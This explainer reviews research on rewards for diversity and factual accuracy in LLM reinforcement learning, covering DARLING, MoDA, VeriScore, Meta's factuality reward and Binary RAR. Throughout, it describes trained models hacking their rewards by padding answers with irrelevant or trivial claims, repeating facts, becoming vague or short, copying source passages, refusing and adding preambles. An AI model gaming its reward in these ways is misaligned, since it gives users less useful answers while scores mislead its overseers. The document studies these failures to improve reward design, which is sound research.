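For open-ended writing, Li and colleagues' method, DARLING, multiplies the quality and diversity scores. To measure diversity, they train a classifier on human-labelled pairs to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it. In the paper's example, two of four programming jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from two of the other three and scores 2/3. The remaining two jokes score 1. For the story openings, A and B would score 1/2 and C would score 1.

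The reward is

$$r(x, y_i) \times \text{Norm}\big(\text{Div}(y_i)\big)$$

where Norm scales diversity to between 0 and 1. A strange but bad answer therefore earns little. However, an excellent answer with a quality of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.5 scores 0.45, less than a mediocre but unique one with 0.5 and 1. The product also requires positive quality scores, because with a negative score, more diversity would lower the reward.

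| Model | Different answers per prompt | Creative writing, EQ-Bench Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 5.28 | 636 |
| with GRPO | 2.08 | 659 |
| with DARLING | 5.49 | 905 |
| Llama-3.3-70B before training | 2.95 | 737 |
| with GRPO | 2.31 | 1261 |
| with DARLING | 4.26 | 1531 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the creative writing. Among models of similar Elo, the smaller DARLING model did best on originality and avoiding clichés. The gain in quality suggests that a varied group of answers gives GRPO more to learn from.

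DARLING did less well in another group's experiments. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on two sets of prompts. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell from 62.9 percent to 62.7 percent with one set and to 57.9 percent with the other.

### A gate for open-ended answers

*Forty Shades of Blue* proposes its own method, MoDA, which gates the diversity reward on quality. The model answers each prompt six times, under system prompts that assign it a number from "role 1" to "role 6". The reward for answer $i$ is

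$$r_i = \lambda_q\, r_{\text{qual}} + \lambda_d\, g_i\, d_i + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{lang}} + r_{\text{fmt}}$$

The diversity score $d_i$ is the embedding distance to the nearest of the other five answers, so one outlier can't raise the scores of five near-duplicates. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The last three terms penalize excessive length, use of the wrong language, and faulty formatting or mention of the role.

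The threshold depends on the prompt. A reward model scores five answers from the original model, and the threshold is

$$\tau = s_{\min} + \alpha\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the lowest, highest and average scores. If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer can then earn the diversity reward while being worse than the original model's average of 4. This leniency matters because the diversity weight $\lambda_d$ is 100 and the quality weight $\lambda_q$ is 1.

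The paper compares the gate with simple sums of quality and diversity. Accuracy is the average over the seven benchmarks, and distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over pairs of answers to open-ended prompts.

| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
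| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gated | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With a diversity weight of 10, the summed reward produced answers that were almost unrelated to each other and almost always wrong on the benchmarks. The gated reward kept accuracy high even with a weight of 100. In the paper's main results, MoDA raised the distance on the open-ended prompts from 0.132 before training to 0.482.

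These accuracy figures come mostly from multiple-choice, reading and maths questions, so they are weak evidence of the quality of the open-ended answers. Three other tasks have their own quality scores. The score rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on creative prompts but fell slightly on two tests of scientific ideas. When the model was allowed to reason before answering, its distance on the creative prompts rose from 0.258 to 0.800, while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. The gate may have let through many poor answers in that setting. The paper reports no human ratings.

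Some exploits persisted despite the gate and the penalties. After training with MoDA, GLM-4-9B began its answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...", because the quality reward model gave long answers higher scores and the length penalty was too weak to offset this. Removing the preambles raised its score on the creative prompts from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the 4.14 it had before training. GLM also tended to answer in the wrong language, and the designers had to penalise this far more heavily for GLM than for the other models.

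### Inventing names in short stories

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos use an LLM judge to reward diversity rather than embedding distance, which they consider easy to hack. The judge labels each story's genre, tone and narrative style and lists its named entities, such as characters. For genre, tone and style, the reward is highest when the stories in a group are spread evenly over the categories. For example, a group of ten stories scores highest for tone when each of the three tones has three or four stories. If all ten are sombre, each scores 0 for tone.

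Names have no fixed categories, so they need a different formula:

$$R_{\text{ne}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{\nu \in Q} \frac{g(\nu) - 1}{G - 1}\right)^{h}$$

$Q$ is the set of names in the story, $g(\nu)$ is the number of stories in the group that contain the name $\nu$, $G$ is the group size of 10, and $h$ is 5.

Because the formula averages over names, a model can dilute a repeated name by adding new ones. Suppose all ten stories have a heroine called Elara, and one also mentions a Tom who appears in no other story. The average in that story is 0.5, and the reward is $0.5^5$, or 0.03. If the model adds eight passers-by with unique names, the average drops to 0.1 and the reward rises to 0.59, although the heroine is still Elara.

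This is what happened in training. The table gives the average number of names in each group of ten stories.

| Reward for names | Unique names | Repeated names |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28 | 4.7 |
| Formula above | 62 | 2.8 |
| With a penalty for unusual numbers of names | 49 | 2.4 |
| Without averaging | 21 | 2.1 |
| With clipping | 26 | 1.5 |

The version without averaging only adds up the repetitions, so an extra name may lower the reward but can never raise it. As a result, the model used fewer names. The chosen version, clipping, replaces $|Q|$ with a limit $u$ whenever a story has more than $u$ names, where $u$ is the number the original model typically used. If $u$ is 3, the story with eight passers-by earns 0.13 instead of 0.59.

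The total reward includes a gate:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{qual}} & \text{if } R_{\text{qual}} < \tau \\ R_{\text{qual}} + R_{\text{div}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{div}}$ averages the four diversity scores. $R_{\text{qual}}$ is the share of three checks that a story passes: it follows the prompt, is complete, and contains no remarks to the user. The threshold $\tau$ is 2/3, so a story may fail one check and still earn the diversity reward. Malformed stories, including any under 50 words, get −1. The model also tended to write shorter stories. With one of the length penalties tested, the average length still fell from 481 words to 366, while a linear penalty kept it at 484.

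Continued pretraining on fiction raised Llama-3.1-8B's average diversity score from 0.378 to 0.570, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.705. Without the continued pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the score only to 0.447.

These scores come from the same measures as the training reward, so the human ratings are more informative. Three people rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. The comparison included DQO and an earlier method, DDPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected stories.

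| Method | Embedding distance | Human rating, diversity | Human rating, quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQO | 0.135 | 2.82 | 4.01 |
| DDPO | 0.236 | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | 0.226 | 3.87 | 4.02 |

DDPO's stories had the greatest embedding distance, but readers rated them much less diverse than the new method's. Only 1.7 percent of DDPO's stories were complete, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suspect that readers give little credit for differences among bad stories. They also trained a version of the new method that used embedding distance as the diversity reward. Its stories were as far apart as the full method's (0.230), but its score for variety of style was 0.237, lower than the original model's 0.291.

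### Differences that don't matter to a reader

A quality gate checks whether each answer is good enough, but not whether a reader would care about the differences between answers. One prompt in Li and colleagues' paper asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. Before training, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it named Fossil, Coach and, twice, Bellroy, each with a few sentences of unrequested justification. The paper counts the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons, but both would send a shopper to the same website.

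*Forty Shades of Blue* asks models for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles of the trained model named six different books, but four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These titles suggest the model had partly learned to vary a pattern, and the four books probably don't all appear often on such lists.

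The short-story reward has a similar gap because none of its four diversity scores covers plot. Ten complete stories could all have a stranger arrive, reveal a secret and leave, and still earn the full diversity reward if their names, genres, tones and styles differed enough. The readers' rating of 3.87 suggests that the trained model's stories differed in more than these features, but the readers did not rate plot separately.

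## How do models exploit rewards for factual accuracy?

A factual reward can favour facts that readers didn't ask for, just as a diversity reward can favour differences that they don't care about. A model can also raise its factual score by stating the obvious, repeating itself or saying very little. In each case the reward is incomplete, even if the verifier judges every claim correctly.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

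Long answers mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in ChatGPT's short biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that about 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. *FActScore* therefore scores each piece separately, and later methods do much the same.

Suppose a biography contains the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won three Nobel Prizes." A language model splits it into three claims: Curie was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, and she won three Nobel Prizes. A search system retrieves passages about each claim, and a language model judges whether the passages support the claim. They support the first two claims but not the third, because Curie won only two prizes. If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, its factual precision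 is $F/T$, so this sentence scores 2/3.

Min and colleagues first had people check claims against Wikipedia, which cost about $4 per answer, and then automated the process. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2024, SAFE and VeriScore, that extended the approach beyond biographies. SAFE searches the web, rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense on its own, and discards claims irrelevant to the prompt. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm. It doesn't filter for relevance, because its designers argued that SAFE's filter also discarded many claims worth checking.

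How a metric scores irrelevant facts matters once the score is used as a reward. In FActScore's human evaluation, an irrelevant fact counted towards the total but never as supported, so it lowered the score. Under VeriScore, a true but irrelevant claim counts as much as a true and relevant one.

### Why missing facts are hard to count

Precision depends only on the claims in the answer, but recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, requires a list of those facts. Curie's two Nobel Prizes obviously belong on the list for her biography, but her honeymoon may not. The list should also be much shorter for a one-paragraph answer than for an essay.

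A reward that measures precision but not recall gives the same perfect score to an answer with one claim as to an answer with fifty, provided every claim is correct. The one-claim answer is far easier to write. Min and colleagues found that models make more mistakes later in an answer, so stopping early tends to raise precision.

VeriScore estimates recall by comparing the number of supported claims with a constant $K$, the median number of claims that a pool of models makes on prompts from the same dataset:

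$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{F}{K}\right)$$

It then computes F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The choice of pool strongly affects the result. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies using values of $K$ from different pools and got 0.442 with $K = 5$ and 0.331 with $K = 29$. The estimate also counts supported claims of any kind, so twenty facts about radium mining could fill the quota for Curie's biography.

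Li and colleagues at Baidu use checklists to measure recall, but only of the listed facts. The checklists include only facts that the starting model already expresses, presumably so that training doesn't reward guesses about things it never learned.

### Meta's three-term reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues at Meta tried to reward precision without encouraging short or irrelevant answers. Their reward is

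$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge prefers the answer to the reference}]$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, with smaller gains as the number of supported claims grows. The third is a bonus for relevance and general quality, based on a judge's comparison of the output with the starting model's answer. The starting model is also the judge. An output without the required tags for reasoning and answer gets a reward of −1 instead.

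An early experiment showed why the third term was necessary. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model answered that he was an immigration attorney about whom few details were available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail but hardly mentioned Wildes.

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most precise of ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, then ran GRPO on 4,000 more questions with four answers each. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

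| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

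With precision as the only reward, the model made far fewer errors, but GPT-4o judged its answers to be worse than the starting model's. Its answers contained more supported claims (30.0 versus 23.5), so the model exploited the reward by writing irrelevant content rather than by keeping its answers short.

The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. One correct claim scores 0.50, ten score 0.91 (10/11), and fifty score 0.98. Amatya and colleagues point out that the precision term therefore favours longer answers even when $\lambda$ is zero.

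Adding the detail term raised precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate was only 36.9 percent. The model had added general statements that were true but not very relevant. Such statements are easy to get right, so the average answer gained 8.3 supported claims and only 0.4 unsupported ones.

The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50 percent. Chen and colleagues chose the version with precision and relevance as their main model, so its reward has no separate detail term.

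Their evidence for brevity comes from training on fixed sets of answers and from earlier studies with the same finding. The initial fine-tuning raised precision to 55.9 percent but reduced the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Because the more accurate answer in a pair tends to be shorter, the model can learn to write short answers. They avoided this by using only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most 10 percent. The resulting model made 25.7 supported claims per answer, but its win rate was only 37.8 percent.

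### What the relevance bonus can outweigh

The relevance bonus is small compared with the precision term. With the main model's settings, $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, an on-topic answer that has 40 supported claims out of 50 and earns the bonus would get a reward of 40/51 + 0.1, or 0.88. An off-topic answer with 50 supported claims out of 50 would earn no bonus but still get 50/51, or 0.98, so training favours the off-topic answer.

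The relevance bonus can make up only for a gap smaller than $\mu$. In this example, the on-topic answer would need at least 45 supported claims to win. A strong detail term makes this worse. With $\lambda = 0.1$, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.07, which is most of the relevance bonus, compared with only 0.007 when $\lambda = 0.01$. This is consistent with the ablation, where the win rate fell below 50 percent at the higher $\lambda$.

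A larger $\mu$ would make off-topic answers less rewarding, but it would also give more influence to the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model whose preferences can also be exploited. The ablation includes only $\mu = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so it doesn't show which value best balances these effects.

Chen and colleagues used only automatic judges, because checking long answers by hand was too expensive. They used different judge models for training and evaluation, which reduces the risk that the policy just learned the quirks of one model. But both stages used VeriScore's procedure, so they share any weakness in it.

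One of the paper's examples is a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The starting model invented many dates and figures, and the trained model avoided most of them. But the trained model's answer mentions twice that the hospital opened in 1736 to care for the poor, and twice that it covers a wide range of medical specialties. It also calls the emergency department one of the city's busiest, whereas the starting model invented a number of visits. The vaguer claim is more honest, but it is also easier to get credit for.

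### Later tests of the Meta method

Other groups have had mixed results with similar rewards. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own method. Averaged over five benchmarks, F1@K rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is from the model family that Meta used. It rose from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B but fell slightly for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. These scores also come from VeriScore, so they can't reveal irrelevant answers.

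Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Meta's result directly, using about a tenth of the training steps and updating only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual questions, compared with about 20 points on each in the original paper. The number of supported claims fell slightly. The team regards this as a test of the smaller training budget, not a refutation of the method.

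Their answers drift off topic in the same way as the one about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model admitted having no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84. For Rangi Te Kanawa, it wrote about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa instead, and the answer scored 0.67.

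These examples come from a first run that left out the relevance term by mistake. A second run included it, but the results hardly changed. The judge preferred the model's answer about a third of the time, so the bonus contributed only about a tenth of the average reward.

Amatya and colleagues define filler as claims that are supported but irrelevant, and they found that the reward rises with the amount of filler in an answer. However, their experiment doesn't show that training on the reward produced more filler. The Meta-style model included filler in 36 percent of its biographies, while the other methods that wrote long answers did so in up to 46 percent.

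Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97 percent of the claims that VeriScore had accepted, so the reward's main weakness was its incompleteness rather than false claims being accepted. They confirmed only 65 percent of VeriScore's rejections, so a reward based on it can penalise true claims when the search finds no good evidence for them. This gives the model another reason to prefer well-known facts.

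### Saying less

Amatya and colleagues also trained a model with FAITH, a method built for short questions, and its biographies averaged three words. It had the highest precision on biographies of all the models they compared, 37.4 percent against the starting model's 35.1, but its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, against the starting model's 12. The biographies were probably this short because FAITH's training answers were short, so the result shows a flaw in precision as a metric more than a case of reward hacking.

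Reinforcement learning can also lead models to give brief, uninformative answers. This happened when Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a reward whose main term was 1 if every claim had support and 0 otherwise. They describe the behavior as reward hacking.

| Benchmark | Claims per answer | Share of claims correct |
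|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (answers from a supplied document) | 8.5 → 4.5 | 83.6% → 92.6% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 16.6 → 5.2 | 28.7% → 52.2% |
| LongFact (general factual questions) | 22.6 → 11.2 | 89.9% → 96.2% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the average number of correct claims per biography, which fell from about 4.8 to 2.7. Readers therefore learned less, though they also saw far fewer errors. Part of the drop occurred because the trained model refused about 30 percent of the biography requests. The same training rewarded refusals on short questions, and this behavior evidently carried over to biographies.

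The reward already included a penalty of up to 0.2 for answers with little information. Wang and colleagues tried two alternatives. In the first, an LLM judge gave a bonus to answers it rated more informative than the starting model's. This didn't increase the number of claims, probably because the judge scored short, accurate answers above long ones full of errors. In the second, the bonus was the new answer's claim count divided by the original's. The model then wrote more claims, but its accuracy was the lowest of the variants tested.

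Meta's extra terms don't reliably prevent brevity either. In *From Refuse to Richness*, the same group (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined an all-or-nothing factual term with Meta's detail and relevance terms, each with a weight of 0.1. Qwen3-4B rose from 16.0 claims per answer to 19.9, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19.4 to 8.9. The small loss of reward for dropping claims helps explain the Llama model's result. If all the claims are correct, cutting 19 to 9 lowers the reward from the detail term by only about 0.07, while an answer without any unsupported claim earns a full point.

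A third experiment used a graded reward, the share of sentences that the supplied passages support. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO to answer questions from five retrieved passages. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 percent, while the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The share of words copied from the passages in runs of five or more rose from 39 to 73 percent. The answers also became less useful, as a measure of how often they contained the correct short answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6 percent.

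Copying works because the passages almost always support their own sentences. A single supported sentence also earns the full reward, unlike with Meta's precision term, which may be why the model wrote so little. But the two experiments differ in other ways, including the model and the source of the facts.

### Trivial and repeated claims

A model that has to write more can still avoid risk by stating obvious facts. Suppose a biography has ten claims, five of them supported. It scores 5/11, or 0.45, on Meta's precision term. If the model adds the person's profession in ten different wordings, and the verifier counts each as a supported claim, the score rises to 15/21, or 0.71. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the detail term adds another 0.1.

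The verifier may well count each restatement of a fact as a separate claim. Amatya and colleagues found a biography that received separate credit for several near-identical statements that its subject was a community leader and activist. In another, VeriScore accepted bare song titles as supported claims.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how far such padding can raise a score. They wrote a few sample biographies full of truisms or repetition, had a model produce more in the same style, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 on the output. They designed a filter, also called CORE, that removes uninformative and repeated claims before the verifier checks the rest.

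| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 scored far above an ordinary Mistral model by writing trivial claims. Repetition helped GPT-2 less, perhaps because a model must know at least one fact about a person before it can repeat one.

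CORE starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this is a person". The weight of a claim $c$ is

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{the truisms})$$

so a claim that follows from the truisms has a weight near zero. CORE then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. The filter lowered the score of ordinary biographies only slightly, but it lowered the score of ordinary medical answers from 83.4 to 71.3 percent, so it may also discard some useful claims. Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained the models to write badly, and they tested CORE as an evaluation method and not as a training reward. The experiment therefore shows that the exploit is available, not that reinforcement learning finds it.

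A simpler defence is to charge for every claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses the reward

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

where $N$ is the number of claims, $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost. A claim with probability $p$ of being correct adds $p - \epsilon$ on average, so guessing pays only if $p$ is greater than $\epsilon$. This discourages long lists of doubtful claims. It doesn't discourage truisms, which are almost certain to be correct and earn nearly $1 - \epsilon$ each.

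Pham and colleagues found that vacuous sentences became more common during reinforcement learning. They call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. When they added a copying penalty to their reward, the share of vacuous sentences rose from 21.5 to 67.4 percent, and the model declined to answer 64.5 percent of the questions.

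Authored-Sentence Credit credits a sentence only if the passages support it, the model didn't copy it, and it isn't vacuous. The method also calculates a separate advantage for each sentence by comparing its credit with that of every other sentence in the group. A copied sentence therefore ranks last, even in a high-scoring answer.

Across four models and five datasets, the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38 percent after training, and the number of supported ones rose by a median of 46 percent. Human annotators checked answers from one of the models and found 24.8 percent of its sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2 percent before training. Two LLM judges rated the trained models' whole answers about as good as the original models'.

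However, the method gives no credit for declining to answer, and the trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

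## Is an all-or-nothing factual reward harder to exploit?

Most of the rewards in the previous section gave partial credit, so a model could raise its score by adding claims that were easy to get right. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses an all-or-nothing reward called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), which gives an answer 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise. For each training prompt, the researchers saved up to ten web pages in advance. When the policy writes an answer, a search program picks eight passages from these pages, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the whole answer. The training also uses a KL penalty.

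The researchers expect less hacking because changing an answer's style or wording doesn't raise the reward while the answer still contains an error. For example, a biography could raise its precision term by restating the person's profession ten times, but this padding wouldn't raise its Binary RAR score. The biography scores 0 if a document contradicts any of its claims, and it already scores 1 if it has no errors.

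### The results for Qwen3-8B

The hallucination rate in this table is the share of an answer's claims that lack support. WildHallucinations contains questions about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compares answers to general instructions, with an adjustment for length.

| Training reward | Hallucination, biographies | Hallucination, WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval win rate |
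|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| LLM judge of general quality | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0% |
| Graded VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9% |

The paper's headline 39.3 percent cut in hallucination is the drop in the average from 61.9 to 37.5. The higher starting figure of 76.2 is for biographies alone.

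On long answers, the graded reward reduced hallucination almost as much as Binary RAR did. The two differed more in their effect on usefulness. The AlpacaEval win rate fell by about 1.5 percent of its starting value with Binary RAR and by about 23 percent with the graded reward, even though the researchers stopped the graded run after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to limit the damage. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-4B, whose win rate went from 41.7 percent before training to 43.0 percent with Binary RAR and 38.4 percent with the graded reward.

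The researchers report that the policy exploited the graded reward by adding correct but irrelevant information and by replacing informative details with trivially true general statements. In one example, the model trained with Binary RAR gave detailed, structured guidance, while the one trained with the graded reward gave a superficial answer. In another, about American states named after royalty, the Binary RAR model avoided the original model's errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island and included more relevant examples. The researchers selected these examples, so the AlpacaEval scores are better evidence of how widespread the problem was.

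### What the comparison can show

The graded reward seems to have been only the share of supported claims, without the detail and relevance terms in Meta's reward. Meta's model also lost most comparisons when trained on precision alone, but won most when the reward included relevance. Binary RAR may therefore have beaten a baseline with a known weakness that an extra term can partly fix.

The two rewards also differ in more than partial credit. The graded reward requires evidence for each claim, whereas Binary RAR only requires that no evidence contradict the answer. The researchers tried some designs in between:

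- Converting the graded score to pass or fail at 0.5 still made the answers less useful.
- Paying for the share of claims that no document contradicted led to correct but less relevant statements.
- Having the verifier rate each answer from 0 to 10 led the policy to exploit the verifier's taste for certain styles.

These results suggest that Binary RAR needs both the strict threshold and the check of the whole answer. But they don't isolate the effect of removing partial credit, because none of the variants gives a reward only when evidence supports every claim.

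Wang and colleagues tested both the all-or-nothing rule and a graded version that rewarded the share of supported claims in their study of short and long answers. The graded version did slightly better on the share of correct claims and had a smaller advantage in the number of fully correct answers. Partial credit made little difference to accuracy in their setting.

### Short answers pass more often

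If each claim is independently correct 98 percent of the time, an answer with $n$ claims has no errors with probability $0.98^n$, which is 82 percent for 10 claims and 36 percent for 50. Each added claim lowers the chance of a reward, however useful it is to the reader, so the reward favours short answers.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* offers a theoretical defence. It shows that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. This follows from the standard formula for the best possible policy with a reward $r$ and a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$:

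$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

All error-free answers get a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, which leaves their relative frequencies unchanged. A graded reward would shift probability towards whichever error-free answers happened to score highest.

However, error-free answers tend to be short. Suppose the starting model writes 10-claim and 50-claim answers equally often, and each claim is right 98 percent of the time. Among the error-free answers, 69 percent have 10 claims. If each claim is right only 90 percent of the time, that share rises to more than 98 percent. A policy's answers can therefore become much shorter without violating the theorem.

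The researchers reply that their model mostly dropped incorrect claims. After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B's biographies averaged 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. If the model had cut claims at random, about four correct ones would have remained. Its AlpacaEval answers also became shorter, but its win rate without the length adjustment stayed almost the same (59.4 percent before and 59.3 percent after).

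This result depends on the KL penalty. When the researchers lowered the coefficient from 0.003 to 0.001, the policy exploited the reward with short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate dropped. The claim in the paper's lay summary that models can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers is therefore too strong. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B without a KL penalty, the number of correct claims in its biographies fell by almost half. They also rewarded refusals, so the missing penalty may not be the only cause.

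An all-or-nothing reward can also leave the policy with too little to learn from. Before training, only 5 percent of Qwen3-4B's biographies in Wang and colleagues' test were fully correct. At that rate, about two-thirds of groups of eight answers would contain no fully correct answer, and the policy would learn nothing about accuracy from those groups under GRPO. Binary RAR's check is more lenient because a claim can pass without supporting evidence.

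### What a contradiction check lets through

That leniency lets a model write vaguely without losing the reward. The instructions tell the verifier not to count omissions as errors, and to accept statements missing from the documents unless the documents contradict them. A biography that calls its subject "a respected figure who made lasting contributions" would pass. An invented childhood anecdote would also pass if none of the eight passages covered the subject's childhood.

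Off-topic answers probably pass too, since the saved pages come from a search for the prompt. Those pages would contain little to contradict the answer about Diego Suarez that explained what garden designers do in general.

Under binary RAR, the policy earns no extra reward for adding such material to an answer that is already free of errors. But it can still earn more reward by replacing a date that might be wrong with "in the early twentieth century", or a specific award with "several honours".

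The evaluation rules out some of these exploits better than others. It counts claims without evidence as unsupported, so the hallucination rate would have risen if the model had invented many claims. The steady AlpacaEval score makes a large shift to vague answers unlikely, at least for general instructions. The steady number of correct claims is weaker evidence, because a trivial claim counts as much as a precise one. Amatya and colleagues did not test Binary RAR, but they found that filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that wrote long answers.

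### A second comparison

Luo and colleagues trained five models with each kind of reward. Their graded reward included terms for detail and relevance. The table shows F1@K, which combines precision with an estimate of recall, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Graded reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
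| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Binary RAR and the graded reward are never more than 0.7 points apart. For Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR gave higher precision (62.7 against 60.3) and lower recall (76.2 against 78.0), as expected if it favours shorter answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the differences were small and in the opposite direction.

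This near-tie doesn't settle whether Binary RAR is harder to exploit. F1@K doesn't penalise irrelevant claims, which were one of the exploits in the first comparison. It also gives the graded reward an advantage, because the two measure much the same thing. Binary RAR had a far weaker effect here than in the first comparison, reducing Qwen3-8B's share of unsupported claims only from 39.8 to 37.3 percent. The two experiments used different training prompts and benchmarks, which may explain part of the difference.

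Luo and colleagues' own method, calibration-aware generation, did better than both rewards. It teaches the model to judge which parts of its reasoning are reliable before it writes the answer:

1. The model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what rests on reliable steps and removing or softening the rest.
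4. The model learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

A smaller model can then train further by matching the word probabilities of a larger model that has already learned the method.

The threshold has a simple justification. If a correct claim is worth $u_1$ and a wrong one costs $u_2$, including a claim pays when its probability of being correct is at least

$$\tau^* = \frac{u_2}{u_1 + u_2}$$

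With equal values the threshold is 0.5, and thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 worked best in the experiments. But under an all-or-nothing reward, adding even a claim that is 99 percent certain lowers the expected reward.

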